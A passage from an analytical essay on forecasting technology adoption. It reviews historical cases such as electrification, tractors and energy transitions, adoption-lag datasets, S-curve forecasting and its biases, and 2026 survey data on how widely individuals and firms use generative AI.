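Later work identified expensive labour as another likely cause. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) measures growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in US manufacturing. This growth rose from 0.2% a year in 1909–19 to 5.3% in 1919–29. It increased in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the causes must have been widespread.

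Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The First World War and then new laws ended this, and in the 1920s the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. This suited electrified factories, where an unreliable worker could disrupt the flow of production. David and Wright also suggest that the war had delayed investment in unit drive, so some of the surge was catch-up.

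Electrification and high wages arrived together in the United States, so their effects are hard to separate using American data alone. By the late 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, and British real wages had also jumped after the First World War. Yet total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Japan's rate rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%.

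In 2014, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared manufacturing in five countries, including these three, and found no general productivity boost from electrification. The American surge is therefore a poor base rate for how much a general-purpose technology will raise output.

Some later adopters electrified faster than the United States. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903, and by 1930 Japan's factories had switched to it more completely than American ones. Japanese firms could buy a technology that others had already developed, and many small workshops had no steam engines to replace, so a small motor was their first powered machine. Britain also caught up quickly once it built a national grid, mostly between 1929 and 1933. If, as David and Wright argue, followers can skip many of a pioneer's mistakes, the 40-year American delay is too long a base rate for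 countries that adopt later.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that the dynamo was a bad guide to computers because the price of computing power had fallen much faster than the price of electricity. David estimated in reply that the real price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The real price of electricity fell by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Triplett thought the computing figure was too low, and the two still disagreed about how to measure it. David also argued, more persuasively, that the pace of adoption depends on how hard it is to change everything around the new technology, and that a lower price helps with only part of that.

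David also warned that the dynamo's history could not reveal the future path of computers. He used it only to argue that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in them. The same caution applies to AI forecasts based on the history of electricity.

### Why farmers kept their horses

Steam engines did not immediately reduce the number of horses. Railways took long-distance traffic away from stagecoaches and wagons, but horses still carried passengers and goods to and from stations, so their work increased with rail traffic. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that Britain had about 3.3 million horses at the start of the 20th century, more than twice as many as in the 1810s. Someone who saw the first locomotives and predicted the end of the working horse would have been wrong for more than 70 years. Railways explain only part of the increase, because population growth and rising incomes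 would have raised the number of horses anyway.

On American farms, the replacement was the petrol tractor. These are rounded figures from official US statistics:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million | 1,000 |
| 1920 | 26 million | 250,000 |
| 1930 | 19 million | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
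| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Early tractors were poor value for most farmers. They were heavy and unreliable, and they could plough or drive a threshing machine but were little use for weeding between rows of maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for the other jobs, much as a factory with group drive kept its belts. The Farmall, which International Harvester introduced in 1924, was the first successful tractor that could also work between rows. Rubber tyres followed in the 1930s.

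Horses also became cheaper to keep as tractors spread, because falling demand lowered the price of horses and feed. A farmer with a healthy team and a field of oats could reasonably wait several years before buying a tractor.

In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri built a model in which farmers face no obstacles to buying tractors and choose the cheapest way to farm. The model reproduces the slow spread of tractors once it includes improvements in the machines and changes in farm wages. Labour was cheap in the 1930s, so labour-saving machines were worth less. Debt, habit or lack of information may still have played a part, but slow adoption alone is not evidence of them. The result also means that anyone forecasting adoption from the first tractors would have needed to predict how much tractors would improve.

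### How fast can an energy transition go?

Energy researchers disagree about whether changes in energy sources have to take decades. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil has long argued that they do. In *Energy Transitions* (2010), he traces each fuel's share of the world's energy. Coal rose from about 5% in 1840 to 50% around 1900. Natural gas reached 5% around 1930 and took another 55 years or so to reach 25%.

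The economist Roger Fouquet reached a similar conclusion from British history. In *The Slow Search for Solutions* (2010), he examined changes in how people obtained heat, power, transport and light. On average, these changes took more than a century from innovation to dominance, including a main diffusion phase of nearly 50 years.

Benjamin Sovacool, who studies energy policy, answered in *How Long Will It Take?* (2016) with a list of much faster changes. France got about 4% of its electricity from nuclear power in 1970 and nearly 40% in 1982. Ontario got about a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none by the end of 2014. Indonesia moved tens of millions of households from kerosene to gas stoves in a few years.

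Most of these facts are compatible, because the two sides measure from different starting points. France's nuclear expansion looks fast if it is measured from the government's decision in 1974 to build reactors on a large scale. But France had been operating reactors since the 1950s, and the new ones used an American design. The change took more than 40 years if it is measured from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet argued in a reply to Sovacool that many of his cases left out the long period in which others had developed the technology.

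American factory electrification could support a forecast of either slow or fast AI adoption, depending on the period measured. Electricity took 46 years to go from the first motor in 1883 to 78% of factory power in 1929. Measured from 1904, when its share was 11%, it took 25 years to reach 78%. The rise from 25% to 53% took only ten years.

Scale also matters, because a global share combines countries that start at different times and so usually rises more slowly than the share in any one of them. Hybrid maize, for example, spread more slowly across the United States as a whole than within Iowa, because other states started later. Smil's figures cover all energy use, while the French and Ontario cases cover only electricity, where a government or a single utility could decide to replace a few dozen power stations.

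Sovacool's starting point is more useful to a forecaster when a technology already has a substantial share in one country, since the slow years of development have passed. His cases are still a poor source for an average. He chose them because they were fast, so they show how quickly adoption can happen but not how often it happens that quickly.

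## What large datasets of adoption curves show

The average speed of energy transitions depends on which ones are chosen, so someone could get a slower average than Sovacool's by picking slower transitions. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by collecting records for many technologies and countries and analysing them all in the same way. The best-known collection, CHAT, has data on 104 technologies in 166 countries over the last 200 years, according to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*.

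### Dating a technology's arrival from its curve

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, and newer technologies arrived faster. Their 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years, so the estimate varies slightly with the analysis.

Few countries recorded when they got their first telephone or tractor, so the economists inferred it from how use grew later. A graph of phone calls relative to the size of the economy, for countries such as the United States, Japan, Malawi and Pakistan, looks roughly like one curve copied several times and shifted. The sideways shift is the adoption lag. The vertical shift is how much a country uses the technology once it has it. In simplified form, the curve is

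y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D)

- **y** is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t.
- **τ** is the year of invention.
- **D** is the adoption lag.
- **b₁** sets the height of the curve, **b₂** its long-run trend, and **b₃** the strength of the early burst of growth.

The arrival date comes from the last term, which adds b₃/n to the growth rate n years after arrival. If b₃ is 1, the term adds 20 percentage points in the fifth year but only 2 in the fiftieth. So if a country's telephone use was growing very fast when its records began, and its growth rate was falling sharply, telephones had probably arrived only a few years earlier.

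The method often fails. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a version of it to 31 technologies in 139 countries, and only 57% of their estimates were both precise and plausible. The plausibility test was lenient, since an estimate failed only if it put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Among the estimates that passed, the average lag was 41 years. The table gives some of the average lags and how much countries used each technology relative to advanced economies.

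| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
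| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The average lag of 41 or 45 years would have been a bad forecast for most of these technologies. Differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 28%. Because the two overlap, together they account for 72% rather than 86%.

The lags also depend heavily on the choice of invention date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, but Americans were driving electric cars in 1900. Counting from 1900 would add more than 70 years to the lag.

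### How much have adoption lags really fallen?

Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. It has fallen faster in developing economies than in advanced ones, which has narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Part of this decline arises because the data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 cannot show a 50-year lag. Countries that will adopt it late are missing from the average, which makes recent lags look short. The decline is probably still real, because mobile phones reached almost every country within a few decades and telephones did not, but its size is hard to estimate. Fink and colleagues summarise it as a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Only two of their technologies date from after 2000, 3G and 4G,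 with average lags of 7 and 2 years.

Mobile networks are also unrepresentative of new technologies in general. Phone companies already had masts, customers and billing systems when 4G arrived, so introducing it was closer to upgrading a network than to building the first telephone lines.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

Poor countries now get new technologies sooner than they once did, but they still use them less than rich countries do. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013; journal version 2018), Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged over two centuries, while the intensity of use diverged. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries.

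"Intensity" here means the amount of a technology in use relative to the size of the country or its economy, so it rises both when more people get a telephone and when existing users make more calls. Fink and colleagues estimate intensity in developing economies at 44% of the level in advanced economies. They also give a figure of 53% for developing economies, but that average appears to include the advanced economies themselves.

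They also report that the gap in use is now closing for technologies invented since 1990, but the evidence for this is weak. The finding rests entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, for which they measured how many people live within range of a network, so people without a phone can count as users. Their figures for the three digital technologies that people have to buy or use (mobile phones, personal computers and the internet) are all at 50% or below.

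Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that technologies no longer followed a logistic curve once it included the amount of use. This makes sense because the share of households with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but each household can keep using more of it. The paper also found that countries closed gaps in use of a typical technology by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. This is compatible with the divergence Comin and Mestieri found, because the gap for one technology can shrink over time even while each new technology settles at a more unequal long-run level than the last.

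### Technology in 1000 BC and income today

The same countries tend to lead in one technology after another. In earlier work, Comin and Hobijn found that adoption was faster in countries with more education, more open trade, certain types of government, and experience with the technology's predecessor.

*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) extends this idea much further back, scoring the societies that preceded today's countries on the technologies they had in 1000 BC, around AD 1, and in 1500. The scores cover fields such as farming, transport, warfare and writing, and mostly record whether a technology was present. Societies that scored well in one period tended to score well in the next, and the scores for 1500 were strongly associated with income today. The paper's explanation is that having some technologies makes it easier to adopt others.

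Bet On It's *Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club*, a series of blog posts on this kind of research, points out that ancient technology is only mildly predictive when matched to today's countries by location, but highly predictive when matched by ancestry. Matching by ancestry gives the United States a score based largely on Europe instead of on pre-Columbian North America.

Recording only whether a place had an ancient technology is a crude way to measure its use, because copper and iron were present in some places for centuries before they were common. Similarly, a dataset could fairly count the Ottoman Empire as having printing in 1500 because Istanbul had a Hebrew press, but most of the empire's subjects at that time would never see a locally printed book in their own language.

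A more serious problem is that archaeologists have dug far more in some countries than in others. If they have dug less in countries that are poor today, those countries will seem to have had less technology in 1000 BC than they did, and this will account for some of the correlation with modern income. Neighbouring countries also shared empires and inventions, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent cases. A correlation between technology in 1500 and income today could also reflect conquest, since societies with ships and guns took land and wealth from others.

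The persistence may well be real despite all this. It can help a forecaster predict which countries will adopt first, but it helps very little in predicting how many years adoption will take.

### One shape for 120 technologies

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) tried to turn adoption curves into forecasts. Wagenvoort collected 1,362 data series and narrowed them to 120 technologies whose growth was nearly complete. These include 12th-century monasteries, canals, hybrid maize, dishwashers and heart transplants.

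The logistic curve is symmetrical, so growth slows down after the midpoint exactly as it sped up before it. Wagenvoort and three co-authors found that a slightly lopsided curve fits better:

p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−βr(t − t0)))^(1/β)

K is again the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t0 sets the curve's position in time. The new parameter, β, sets the asymmetry, and β = 1 gives the logistic. They use β = 2/3 for every technology, which moves the point of fastest growth from 50% of the ceiling to about 46%. The climb from 50% to 90% then takes about 14% longer than the climb from 10% to 50%.

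After they rescaled all 120 curves to the same ceiling, midpoint and growth rate, this one shape accounted for 93% of the variation. That is impressive for such a mixed collection, but they had fitted each curve with hindsight, and the rescaling removes the differences in ceiling, timing and speed that a forecaster most wants to know. Although the shape was similar across technologies, the speed varied widely. The slowest technologies had an initial growth rate of about 4% a year, at which the formula takes about 147 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. At 50% a year, it takes 12 years.

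Growth rates in the collection have also risen over time. As with adoption lags, some of this rise is due to selection. A technology invented in 1990 had to have almost finished growing by the 2020s to be included, so slow ones from that time are missing.

### Why early curves aim too low

The ceiling Griliches chose for hybrid maize in Louisiana soon looked too low. Wagenvoort's simulations suggest that curves fitted early often underestimate the ceiling.

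The simulations started from a logistic curve with a known ceiling and added random noise. Wagenvoort then fitted curves to the early part of the data and compared the estimated ceilings with the true one, repeating this 10,000 times for each stage of growth. When the technology had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the typical estimate was 40% of the true ceiling, and half of the estimates fell between 20% and 55%. The fitted curves also put the midpoint about three years too early. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve.

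The growth rate was much easier to estimate, because it shows up in every year's data. The ceiling barely affects early growth. When adoption is at 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve grows only 5% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and ordinary noise easily hides the difference. Many combinations of ceiling and midpoint therefore fit the early years almost equally well.

Those results are for a fitting method that matched the simulated noise. A more common method, which fits the curve directly to the raw numbers, gave a better typical estimate, 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Anyone who fits a curve to a few years of AI use faces the same problem.

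Wagenvoort connects the downward bias with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The bias could partly explain the long-run underestimates, though many forecasters have been too pessimistic without fitting any curve.

To correct for fitted ceilings that are too low, Wagenvoort simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and raises the original estimate to match. The correction works well on simulated data with little noise. For electric cars, it predicts a share of about 70% of new car sales in 2030, up from around 20% in 2024. Wagenvoort presents this forecast as an illustration, and it deserves little confidence because it uses only 15 yearly figures, with about four times as much noise as the simulations where the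 correction worked best.

### Forecasting from 5% of the way up

Data on past technologies can supply some of the information missing from early data on a new one. In the second part of the thesis, Wagenvoort and co-authors start each forecast with a range of growth rates and noise levels based on the 120 technologies, plus a wide range of possible ceilings. They then update these ranges with whatever data are available on the new technology. As Kahneman and Tversky recommended, the forecast stays near the record of other cases until there is good evidence about the new one.

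They tested the method by hiding the later part of each record. For the hardest test, they kept only the years before a technology reached 5% of its eventual ceiling, which left enough data for 68 of the 120 technologies. The median error was within a factor of two, even for forecasts decades ahead and in some cases up to a century ahead. An error of that size is large when planning a power grid, but the result is still good for forecasts made from so little data.

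The lopsided curve gave more accurate forecasts than the logistic over every time horizon. It also beat the Gompertz, a more lopsided curve that other forecasters often use, over long horizons. The Gompertz did slightly better over short ones, but its forecasts were usually too low.

A forecast's 90% range should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. The original ranges were somewhat too narrow at the upper end, so the authors widened them. They used the same 120 technologies to decide by how much, although leaving out any one technology barely changed the answer. They had also used the full records to choose β and the starting range of growth rates. The test was therefore not completely blind, but every technology shares these few settings, so choosing them this way probably hasn't made the results look much better.

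The more important limitation is that every technology in the test was one that later completed its curve.

### Solar power against 1,837 scenarios

Base rates and expert scenarios can be compared directly for solar power, which supplied 1.9 of the 31 petawatt-hours (trillion kilowatt-hours) of electricity the world generated in 2024. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collected 1,837 scenarios for its sixth assessment report, most of them from large models of energy, the economy and the climate. In the middle scenario, solar supplies 7.7 petawatt-hours a year in 2050. Wagenvoort's median forecast for that year is about 80, with a 90% range of 13 to 470.

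For wind, the base rates give a median forecast of about 5 petawatt-hours in 2050, with a range of 4 to 17. The median is below the typical scenario, so the method does not give optimistic forecasts for every kind of renewable energy. Wind's growth already seems to be slowing, while solar's is still almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

Nobody can score these forecasts until 2050, but the record so far favours trends over scenarios. Wagenvoort cites research that found scenario projections for solar were often 10 to 20 times too low, partly because modellers had made pessimistic assumptions. Nearly all the major models assumed that solar plants would cost about €1 per watt or more in 2050, but the average cost was already €0.995 in 2019. Extending the trend would have avoided that mistake.

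The IPCC does not present its scenarios as forecasts or assign them probabilities. Modellers use them to explore what would follow from particular policies and costs, which they could not do with a curve based only on past growth. It is a mistake to treat the middle of the collection as the most likely future, though this is tempting when no other forecast is available.

Researchers who use historical growth curves to forecast solar and wind disagree about how fast the transition will be, and some have concluded that a rapid one is unlikely. Wagenvoort attributes such disagreements to the choice of curve, the starting assumptions and the level at which the data are added up. A forecaster who uses past adoption as a base rate therefore has to defend those choices.

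The range for solar is also very wide, because the data can't yet show where growth will slow. Wagenvoort estimates that solar is somewhere between 0.3% and 14% of the way to its ceiling. The top of the range for 2050 is about 15 times all the electricity the world generated in 2024, and the method doesn't account for whether people would want that much electricity or could store it. Details specific to solar are useful here for ruling out the extremes.

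The thesis ends by combining the two approaches. It keeps the scenarios but favours those whose solar and wind growth is consistent with the curve-based forecasts. In the remaining scenarios, the median year for reaching net-zero emissions is 2068, with a 10% chance of getting there before 2050. Combining the methods seems better than choosing between them, though any error in the solar forecast will affect the result.

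### Nuclear power in 1980

The history of nuclear power is a good reason for caution about extrapolating solar's growth. A growth curve would have seemed to offer some guidance for forecasting nuclear demand, although Kahneman and Tversky thought such forecasts had no useful precedents. World nuclear generation rose about ninefold in the 1970s, or roughly 25% a year, not far below solar's recent growth of about 30% a year. It then less than tripled in the 1980s and grew by only about 30% over the whole of the 1990s.

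Someone fitting a curve in 1980 could not have predicted this from the generation figures. Reactors were getting more expensive, electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had planned for, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to stronger opposition and stricter regulation. Wagenvoort treats nuclear separately, as a case of outside disruption, and accepts that the method cannot forecast what would happen if policy changed.

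Solar may well avoid nuclear's fate. Panels are small, factories make millions of them, and their price has fallen steeply as production has grown. But anyone who dismisses the comparison for these reasons is taking the inside view, because the reasons are specific to solar.

### The technologies that drop out

The nuclear series in Wagenvoort's dataset runs from 1965 to 2002. The hydropower series from the same source continues to 2023. The likely reason for the difference is that Wagenvoort cut off the later years of any technology that went into decline. The other steps removed whole series:

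| Reason for removal | Series removed | Distinct technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | – | 339 |
| Fewer than ten data points | 404 | 290 |
| Below 80% of its estimated ceiling | 290 | 216 |
| Too little data from early growth | 211 | 155 |
| Duplicate of another series | 302 | 155 |
| Not a technology, erratic, or no clear ceiling | 34 | 121 |
| Nearly identical to another series | 1 | 120 |

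Each step is reasonable for studying the shape of completed curves, since nobody can check a forecast of a technology's ceiling until the technology reaches it. But together the steps leave a reference class made up almost entirely of technologies that succeeded, at least for a while. The dataset includes world production of the insecticide DDT as a completed S-curve from 1941 to 1965, and the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. It also includes fax machines, with data that stop in 1991.

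Wagenvoort also removed data for individual years that looked like outliers, including American bauxite production during the Second World War and South Korean gold reserves just before the 1997 financial crisis. These events had little to do with diffusion, but wars and financial crises will also interrupt the spread of technologies people are forecasting now.

Wagenvoort acknowledges the bias towards successful technologies and reports similar results from a less filtered set of 154. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choices made in the later steps. It is little evidence about failures, because the extra technologies also had to reach 80% of their ceiling to be included.

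Suppose, for illustration, that two in five technologies stall soon after a promising start, and that a forecaster bases 90% ranges only on the technologies that succeed. The ranges will contain the outcome for 90% of the successes, but if they miss every technology that stalls, they will be right only 54% of the time overall. Nearly all the extra misses will be forecasts that were too high.

The method also tends to push forecasts up when data are scarce, because it starts by assuming that the ceiling is most likely well above anything observed so far. This was true of every technology in the dataset at the 5% mark because of how the dataset was built, but it is one of the main uncertainties for a new technology. Fitting curves early biases forecasts downward and leaving out failed technologies biases them upward, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

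The dataset also cannot provide a base rate for how widely technologies are eventually adopted, because Wagenvoort measures each one against its own ceiling. A technology that levelled off at 5% of households would look the same as one that reached every household. Forecasting what share of firms will eventually use AI would require a different comparison.

The international datasets similarly leave out technologies that failed to spread. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their average lag of 41 years excludes any technology that most countries tried and dropped.

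A dataset that included failures would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the products in a trade catalogue or the exhibits at an industrial fair. A list of telephone services on sale in 1970, for example, would have included AT&T's Picturephone, a video phone that the company withdrew within the decade because so few people wanted one. Researchers would then follow every item for decades, including those that never found a buyer. They would measure use as a share of all potential adopters, record when people stopped, and keep the data affected by wars and bans. This would be slow work, because companies rarely keep publishing figures for products that flop.

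## How fast AI is being adopted, and compared with what

In the autumn of 2026, about 60% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. About 25% of American firms used any kind of AI, and workers spent about 5% of their work hours using generative AI. Whether AI adoption looks faster or slower than that of earlier technologies depends largely on which of these figures a forecaster uses.

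### People who use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every three months since August 2024. They ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and ask everyone else only whether they use it. The figures up to May 2026 come from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the last row comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

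| Survey | Adults who use generative AI | Employed adults who use it for work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

AI use at work fell by almost five percentage points between May and August 2026. Each survey includes about 3,500 employed people, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. Some workers may have stopped using AI, or the August respondents may have differed from earlier ones in a way that the survey's weighting does not correct. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, one other recent survey also showed use at work falling, while Gallup's showed it rising.

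*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) first estimated that 39.6% of adults used generative AI in late 2024, but the 2026 journal version revised the share to 45%. The revised series shows about 15 points of growth in under two years. Comparing the latest figure with the original estimate would overstate that growth as 21 points.

Because the survey company recruits online, its respondents may be more comfortable with technology than most people. A comparison with a Pew Research Center survey, which samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access, is fairly reassuring. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues' original estimate for later that year was 28 or 29%. The comparison isn't exact, since Pew asked earlier, which would lower its figure, and asked about any past use, which would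 raise it.

Survey wording also affects measured adoption rates. In early 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 employed Americans how often they used AI in their role. Half said they used it at least a few times a year, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Someone who tried a chatbot twice last year would count in Gallup's 50%, but might well answer no when asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

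*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 32% of workers in six European countries. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics account for 55% of the gap. Together with differences in whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they account for nearly all of it, although employers may be more likely to encourage the use of a tool that their staff already like.

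### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, and roughly a tenth of them answer. In September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. By late 2025, about 10% had.

In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including office tasks such as drafting emails, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to 17.3%. The jump reflects the new question rather than a sudden change in firms' behaviour, so the old and new figures should not be treated as one series. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every reading since the change, ending at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Its figure for the survey that closed on 3 May, 19.8%, matches the one in the Bureau's *Large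 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The Bureau has since changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The first two readings with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

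Willison also recalls a September 2025 chart that the investment firm Apollo made from the same survey, which showed AI use at firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12%. The survey question has since changed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but use at those firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The drop in workers' use in August 2026 may prove just as brief.

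Comparisons with Europe also depend on how the survey question is worded. The European Commission's figure of 20.0% for 2025 counts use for any purpose, and European firms appear to be ahead when it is set beside the Census Bureau's 10% for the same year. Bick and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* that five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it to produce goods or services. On that narrower measure, American firms were ahead in 2025, with 7% using AI compared with 4% in the European Union.

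### Why 25% and 69% can both be right

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 18% at the time and 25% a year later.

The way the two surveys count large firms is part of the explanation. The table combines firm sizes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) with Willison's averages of the six Census surveys up to early October 2026. The rate for the smallest group is an approximate average of the rates for four narrower groups.

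| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 95.0% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

About 23% of firms use AI when each firm counts equally, a figure that mostly reflects small firms because there are so many of them. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to about 34%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, made the same adjustment for the winter of 2025–26, which raised the share from 18% to 32%.

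Differences in weighting seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the surveys. The American part of the executives' survey, weighted by employment, gave 78% in November 2025, 60 points above the Census Bureau's figure. The Bureau's own adjustment, which weights its figure the same way, closes only 14 points of that gap. Allen, however, thinks that differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

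The two surveys probably differ partly because they asked different questions. Executives could count uses such as generating text or images, however minor. Firms in the Census survey answered a question about AI use in production for two years before getting a broader one, and Allen suggests that they may still think only substantial use counts. Bick and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that even the broader question misses some use.

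The surveys also differ in who answers them. About a tenth of the Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. A chief executive is more likely to know, but may feel some pressure to sound up to date.

Spending records avoid some of these problems but have others. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card provider, were paying for AI by September 2026. Ramp's customers may be quicker than most firms to buy software, and the figures leave out free chatbots and AI built into other programs.

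The Census series is the best of these for forecasting the share of firms that use AI, because its sample resembles the real mix of American firms and the Census Bureau has asked the same question many times. The executives' survey is more useful as an upper limit on how many people work somewhere that uses AI at all.

### How much they use it

More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, and the average was 1.5 hours. American workers spent 5.3% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2026, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. If users and non-users work similar hours, this is roughly five hours a week for each person who uses it for work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a share of 6.3% in May, so intensity of use fell along with the number of users.

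Far fewer workers use generative AI every day than use it at all. In November 2025, 40.7% of employed adults used it for work, 35.2% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which they did with AI's help. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the workers who perform them, and nobody reported using it to drive a truck. The highest share of workers using AI for a task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, according to Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title.

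Even people doing the same task often differed in whether they used AI for it. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes some effort but carries over between tasks. If so, use per adopter could keep rising after the share of people using AI levels off, as it did with telephones and electricity. The early adopters may also have been keener people who would have used AI for more tasks anyway.

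Hours spent using AI are becoming a poorer measure of adoption as AI takes on longer jobs. A programmer might spend five minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone for an afternoon, and a survey of hours would record only the five minutes. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, captures more of this work. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of its business customers by usage generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms. Some of that gap exists because OpenAI picked the top group by usage, and a wasteful agent also generates a lot of tokens.

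So far, few executives have noticed much effect from AI on their business. More than 90% said it had not changed employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no change in sales per employee. Similarly, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not affected their total employment over six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Firms had answered almost the same way two years earlier.

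In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time workers report saving rises from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.1% in August and 2.2% in early 2026. This is compatible with what executives reported, because workers may spend the saved time on a longer break or a more careful draft, and a 2% gain would be hard to spot in a firm's sales.

*Mind the Gap* reports a much larger association. American industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth from 2022 to 2025, relative to their earlier trend. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference, and it seems too large for that. In the same study, AI users saved about 5% of their time on average, so if another 10% of workers used it, that should save only about 0.5% of total hours. AI might raise productivity in ways other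 than saving time, but it is more likely that productivity in the industries using it most was also growing faster for other reasons.

### Faster than the PC and the internet?

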